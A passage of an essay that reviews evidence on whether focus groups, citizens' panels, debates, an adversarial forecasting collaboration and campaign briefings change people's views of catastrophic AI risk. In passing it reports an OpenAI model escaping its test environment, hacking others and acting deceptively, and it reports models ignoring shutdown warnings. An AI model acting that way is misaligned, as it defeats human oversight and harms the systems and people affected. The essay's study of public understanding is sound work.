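A more recent study suggests that the catastrophic version can be made concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. In the July script, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

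For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable and writes that people no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

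Engagious published no numbers, and the August groups had different participants, who heard a script with other changes. Those changes included mentions of science fiction and Hollywood, which may be why participants started talking about *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The finding is still plausible, because it fits the complaints of the machine-learning researchers who wanted evidence instead of philosophy. It suggests that warnings from company heads may not persuade people who distrust them. In the July groups, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

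### What the designs can and can't show

| Study | Compared with | How people answered | Check on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Their own earlier answers | A percentage and a list of three dangers | None reported |
| Wilson | Readers of three other texts | How the reading had affected their concern | None reported |
| Kestin and Soares | Their own earlier answers | Seven ranges | None reported |
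| AI Impacts | Earlier answers, and readers of the music passage | Text box, slider or ranges | Asked people whether they understood |
| Hoes and Gilardi | People who read other headlines or none | Scales of 1–5 and 1–10 | None reported |
| Travis M. | People who read one-sentence definitions | Scale of 0–4 | None reported |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No change measured | Most and least compelling message | None reported |
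| Engagious | Earlier groups with another script | Dials and discussion | None reported |

The last column matters most for judging how well people understand the AI risk argument. None of these researchers reports checking whether participants could restate what they had read. AI Impacts came closest, but people can sincerely say they understand an argument and be wrong. One multiple-choice question would have been a start. After a text about the off-switch problem, researchers could ask why the AI would avoid being switched off: because it fears death, because it hates people, because it couldn't finish its task if it were off, or because a programmer told it to. They could then check whether the people who chose the third answer were the ones who became more worried.

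It's also unclear whether any of the effects last. None of the studies that presented an argument or warning about existential risk reports a follow-up weeks later, though the Existential Risk Observatory refers to earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) shows that a follow-up is feasible. In that study, conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Those people had discussed their own beliefs with the chatbot, so the effect of a text that takes three minutes to read may well wear off sooner.

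### Which explanations the results favour

The deficit model fits these results worst, because it implies that information should have changed many answers. About two-thirds of AI Impacts' participants didn't change theirs at all, and neither did most of the participants at Harvard. The AI experts who read a short passage in Field's survey barely changed theirs either. People who already know the subject well can be just as hard to persuade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and working together barely narrowed the gap.

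The results from the newcomers at Harvard, who had an hour to take in the steps of the argument, give some support to inferential distance. Shorter explanations had little effect, but that isn't strong evidence against it, because a paragraph about instrumental convergence may be too brief to teach the idea. The study of job forecasts doesn't support exponential growth bias. If people stay calm because they think powerful AI is far away, hearing that it was two years off should have alarmed them. But the study gave people a date and didn't teach them to work out the doubling, which is what changed people's minds about the coronavirus.

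Group loyalty seems to affect whom people believe more than how worried they are. Conservatives in the July focus groups rejected technology executives' warnings, but political views didn't predict overall concern about AI among Travis M.'s participants in October 2025. YouGov has since found a clear gap between liberals and conservatives in their views on AI ending humanity.

The curse of knowledge may explain why campaigners rely so heavily on expert opinion, the argument that worked worst in AI Impacts' polls. It can't be the full explanation, because the researchers guessed fairly well which of the other arguments would do badly.

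These studies support fairly well the idea that the premises are weak, or at least that people want better evidence for them. A few brief objections were enough to move the average reader of AI Impacts' arguments in the other direction, and the focus groups took catastrophe seriously only after hearing about a real event. A supporter of the argument can reply that evidence of this kind keeps accumulating, although incidents like the one at Hugging Face still support the argument's second step much better than its third.

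## Citizens' panels, debates and briefings for lawmakers

Most participants in the persuasion experiments read for a few minutes, and the Harvard audience had about an hour. Citizens' panels study a subject for days, and in one project sceptics and worried experts argued about AI for two months. If people reject the AI risk argument mainly because they haven't had time to learn it, these longer formats should change more minds.

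### How a citizens' panel works

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people who study a subject and then advise a government or a company on it. Organisers usually work in five stages:

1. They send thousands of invitations at random, then draw lots among the people who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education.
2. They give members written material with the basic facts and the main arguments on each side. An outside committee may check it for balance.
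3. Members talk in small groups with a moderator and agree on questions for experts.
4. Experts who disagree with each other answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Members vote on proposals or write recommendations together.

A deliberative poll ends with a private questionnaire rather than joint recommendations. Members fill in the same questionnaire before they start, and a control group answers it both times without taking part in the discussion. If both groups become ten points more worried over the same month, the news is a more likely cause than the discussion. Joint recommendations don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the members would have written on the first day.

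Random invitations don't guarantee a representative group. Organisers of Belgium's panel on AI sent out 16,000 invitations and then drew 60 members, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). The EPFL AI Center, which ran a 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, says that meeting in person for four full days limited how representative its group could be. Organisers can correct for age or region, but it's much harder to correct for the curiosity about AI that leads people to take part.

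### What panels on AI have discussed

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the best-designed poll, but also the one least related to catastrophe. In October 2025 it brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that they discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI. A briefing on that law might explain how a program can treat loan applicants unfairly, but it wouldn't have to cover agents, goals or the off-switch problem. The poll therefore can't show how people respond to the AI risk argument. The samples are also small, with margins of error of about 7 percentage points for the national group and 14 for the Colorado group.

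The lab planned a separate forum on AI agents for the same autumn, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal taking part. Its topic is closer to the argument's first step, but its purpose, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, was to find out what an informed public would like AI to do for them. People can decide that a shopping agent should ask before it spends their money without considering whether a more capable agent might resist being switched off.

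Belgium's panel had a broader subject and met over three weekends in 2024. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as a vision of what is and isn't desirable in AI, rather than a list of recommendations. It contained nine key messages, and the one on work was that AI should help people, not replace them, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). A statement from the Press Club in Brussels lists the environment and deepfakes, but not loss of control, as concerns of the panel that EU policy did not sufficiently address. The full report by Missions Publiques compares members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel, but a change in general attitude to AI doesn't show whether members became more afraid of a catastrophe.

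The UK's People's Panel on AI probably heard the most about extreme risks, because it met during the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its members came from across England and spent a week attending public events and questioning experts. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that they also watched a recording of the summit's closing session, in which working groups presented their conclusions. Such summaries seldom include the reasoning, so members may have heard that officials took a danger seriously without learning how training could give an AI system the wrong goals.

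*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) records that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. Someone who fears extinction would want such a body, but so might someone who worries about deepfakes or the power of American companies. We can't tell from this recommendation or the Belgian messages whether anyone's view of catastrophic risk changed. Both are consistent with the opinion polls, in which people who name their own worries tend to mention jobs and misinformation.

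### A debate with a vote before and after

On 22 June 2023, an audience in Toronto voted on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", heard a debate, and voted again. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the resolution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

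Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates (2023), the organiser, says only 3% changed their opinions, while the technology blog Global Nerdy reports a 4% gain for the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell. They won because they gained votes, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

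A shift this small doesn't show that the opponents argued better. If one person in ten on each side had switched at random, the larger side would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, so the opponents would have gained 3.4 points, which is about what happened. The share of people who changed their minds could also be much higher than 3%, because people who switched in opposite directions cancel out.

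The resolution left the audience to decide how likely a disaster must be before AI "poses" a threat, and whether the threat comes from AI systems' own goals or from people who misuse them. A person who thought there was a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably have voted either way. The organiser's description of the event, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), covers ChatGPT, productivity and unregulated development. It is a fair introduction to the controversy, but it doesn't explain the steps of the argument.

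Four speakers shared one evening, so both sides had to rely heavily on what the audience already knew about training and goals. A listener who believed that programmers write an AI system's rules could have voted with LeCun and Mitchell for a reason both would reject.

### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, moved neither side much. Critics suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the argument for AI risk, since AI was only one of many subjects. The institute designed a second project partly to test this criticism.

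This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts took part. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe what they did:

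- The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a well-known advocate of taking AI risk seriously, and other material that staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended.
- Most sceptics attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind.
- Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and each had to summarise the other's views.
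- Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became hostile.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
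| Chance that AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried experts became less worried. The discussion had a smaller effect than this suggests, since three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

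The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a million-year collapse with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. Eight billion people living permanently under AI control would not count. One of the worried experts lowered their estimate because they had shifted some of the probability to an AI takeover instead. But a broader definition would not have removed the disagreement, since the two groups also differed greatly on whether AI would kill most of humanity.

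#### Could they restate each other's arguments?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. They then compared each group's account of its opponents' arguments with the arguments the opponents gave, and the two mostly matched. The sceptics' account of the case for worry included the difficulty of alignment, companies' incentives to be careless, and instrumental convergence. One sceptic wrote on the other side's behalf, "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument".

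The worried experts' summary of the sceptics' views was good but less complete. It included the points that killing everyone would be hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for risk was mostly theoretical. It barely mentioned two of the sceptics' six main points: that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. The sceptics had spent more than twice as long on the project, which may explain the difference.

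The researchers judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. An independent marker who didn't know which side had written each summary would have made the test stricter. The result is still better evidence of understanding than anything in the persuasion experiments.

#### What they still disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The Forecasting Research Institute lists four main disagreements between them: how long AI will take to become far more capable than people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. All four involve forecasts or claims about causes, and Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests' arguments diverge on the same kinds of claims.

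Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For example, a sceptic who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe may think a certain discovery has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Even this was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between participants' estimates. Economic growth and most measures of AI capability were less useful as cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

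Some of the disagreement wasn't specific to AI. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried experts from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried experts were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Since 2023, some models have ignored shutdown warnings to finish a task, and an OpenAI agent has broken out of a test environment. Neither case shows an AI system trying to gain lasting power, but both are closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available at the time. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people again.

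#### Why this is the strongest test

If people reject the AI risk argument because they lack knowledge, supplying that knowledge should remove much of the disagreement. Most studies can't test this properly because they supply too little of it or don't check whether people took it in. In this study, the sceptics read material chosen by their opponents' allies, questioned specialists, spent about two working weeks on the subject, and could describe the argument well, but their views hardly changed. This is strong evidence that someone can understand the AI risk argument and still think its conclusion very unlikely.

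Knowledge may still make a difference to other people. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly and recruited the sceptics from those who had given less than 1% in the earlier tournament. These sceptics had already resisted months of discussion, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. A newcomer with no settled opinion might react differently. The 22 participants are also too few to represent either side.

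The result doesn't show that the sceptics were right, either. Superforecasters' predictions of AI progress have since proved too cautious, though the sceptics' low estimates of the risk didn't depend on AI staying weak.

The word "sceptic" can also give the wrong impression, because several of the sceptics called themselves concerned, and one said that 1% would be a high risk. Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance that most of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. People who disagree widely about the probability can therefore still support the same safety law.

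### What UK lawmakers knew and what they did

Lawmakers matter more than most audiences because they can act on what they learn. The most detailed accounts of briefing them on AI risk come from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. It began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024, usually in sessions of about 45 minutes.

Very few of the lawmakers knew much about AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly deal with local problems, so nobody in the office has time to study AI.

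Lawmakers share several of the public's misunderstandings. Some assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that lawmakers were very surprised to hear that no engineer programs a system to deceive its users or resist shutdown. One parliamentarian was unworried for a more political reason, believing that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

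Lawmakers also asked whether company leaders were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, and how anyone could regulate superintelligence when governments can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. One interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now suggests practical steps earlier in meetings.

ControlAI begins its briefings by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the names of the Nobel laureates and company heads who signed it, rather than by explaining the argument step by step. García Martínez finds that this works much better than asserting the danger. The appeal to experts did badly in AI Impacts' polls, but that appeal included the experts' low probabilities, and the 2023 statement has no numbers. Politicians may also be more used to deciding whom to believe.

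#### From briefing to bill

About one in three of the lawmakers in the first account agreed to support ControlAI's statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that the statement had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By then, nearly half of the lawmakers who attended a meeting and weren't already supporters signed afterwards. The article declares a conflict of interest because its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

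Supporters then acted in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, MPs from several parties proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. One of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, later introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

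These are public actions that anyone can check, so ControlAI has plainly had some influence. They are weaker evidence that lawmakers understand the AI risk argument. García Martínez treats signing as evidence of understanding, but someone could sign because they trust Nobel laureates, dislike technology companies, or want better regulation in general. The statement's first sentence only reports what experts have said. García Martínez also writes that signatures became easier to get after the first 40 or 50, as politicians saw colleagues join. Colleagues' support is a sensible reason to take a subject seriously, but signing for that reason doesn't show that a lawmaker has followed the argument.

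Sobel's speech shows what one supporter took from the campaign. He told Parliament that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, able to improve and copy itself and resist shutdown. García Martínez recommends a very similar line, that companies are building agents and not only tools. In the passages that Pinsent Masons quotes, Sobel explains what such a system could do, but not why it would have the wrong goals.

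We also don't know how much difference the briefings made. ControlAI met people who had agreed to a meeting, didn't test them before or after, and has an incentive to publicise its successes. García Martínez admits that politicians are too polite to say when they think a meeting was a waste of time.

### Independent evidence on what lawmakers know

Other sources support the claim that lawmakers know little about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that the sample was just over 100 MPs and that only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. The MPs were rating their own understanding in 2023, so the poll measures confidence more than knowledge, but politicians have little reason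 to understate what they know.

The American evidence is similar. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 state legislators answered in March. Most used AI in their work, but they were confused and undecided about how to regulate it and who should. Using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach lawmakers about AI policy any more than it teaches the public how chatbots work. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that Congress needs its own independent experts, because it now relies on briefings and seconded staff from industry.

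A congressional discussion in April 2026 turned to fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). The members' specific worries varied widely, as voters' can. One asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about pornographic images of real people, and a third about AI refusing on moral grounds to let the armed forces kill. The third concern is almost the reverse of the usual worry about military AI.

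None of this independent evidence includes a knowledge test. It supports ControlAI's account that lawmakers knew little at the start, but not its account of how much they learned.

### How the choice of briefers steers a result

An accurate briefing can still steer its audience through its choice of subject. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes short presentations that researchers from Oxford gave to MPs and peers in July 2026 on how the UK could secure its own access to the most advanced AI. An MP who heard only the Oxford researchers would think of advanced AI as something Britain needs to get, while one who heard only ControlAI would think Britain needs to ban it. Ministers mostly hear from companies. lgonza counted 8.7 industry participants for every one from outside industry in meetings about AI at the department responsible for technology.

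People with settled views are harder to steer. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration, helped to choose the worried experts and recommended the sceptics' reading. The sceptics still did not become much more worried, which suggests that one-sided material did not easily change their minds. People without settled views may be more easily led. In AI Impacts' first poll, people mostly lowered their estimates after reading an argument with a few brief objections attached. Most members of a citizens' panel probably arrive without settled views.

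Organisers have several ways to limit the problem. Belgium's panel had an oversight committee, but its facilitators also briefed the experts before they spoke, so the facilitators could still influence what members heard. Stanford can use control groups to check whether a discussion changed opinions, but not whether different experts would have changed them in another direction. The institution in charge also matters. The EPFL AI Center ran the Swiss assembly as a producer of independent knowledge about AI. It surely knows the subject, but an AI research centre also benefits when the public supports AI research.

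The adversarial collaboration suggests a better safeguard, in which each side checks how the other describes its views. A supporter of the AI risk argument and a well-informed sceptic could write a panel's briefing together, each approving it only once it described their own case accurately. Organisers could randomly split the panel in two, with one half hearing the supporter first and the other hearing the sceptic first. If the halves reached different conclusions, the order of the speakers would be the likely reason. Members could also restate both cases in their own words before voting, to show readers of the results how many had understood what they were voting on.
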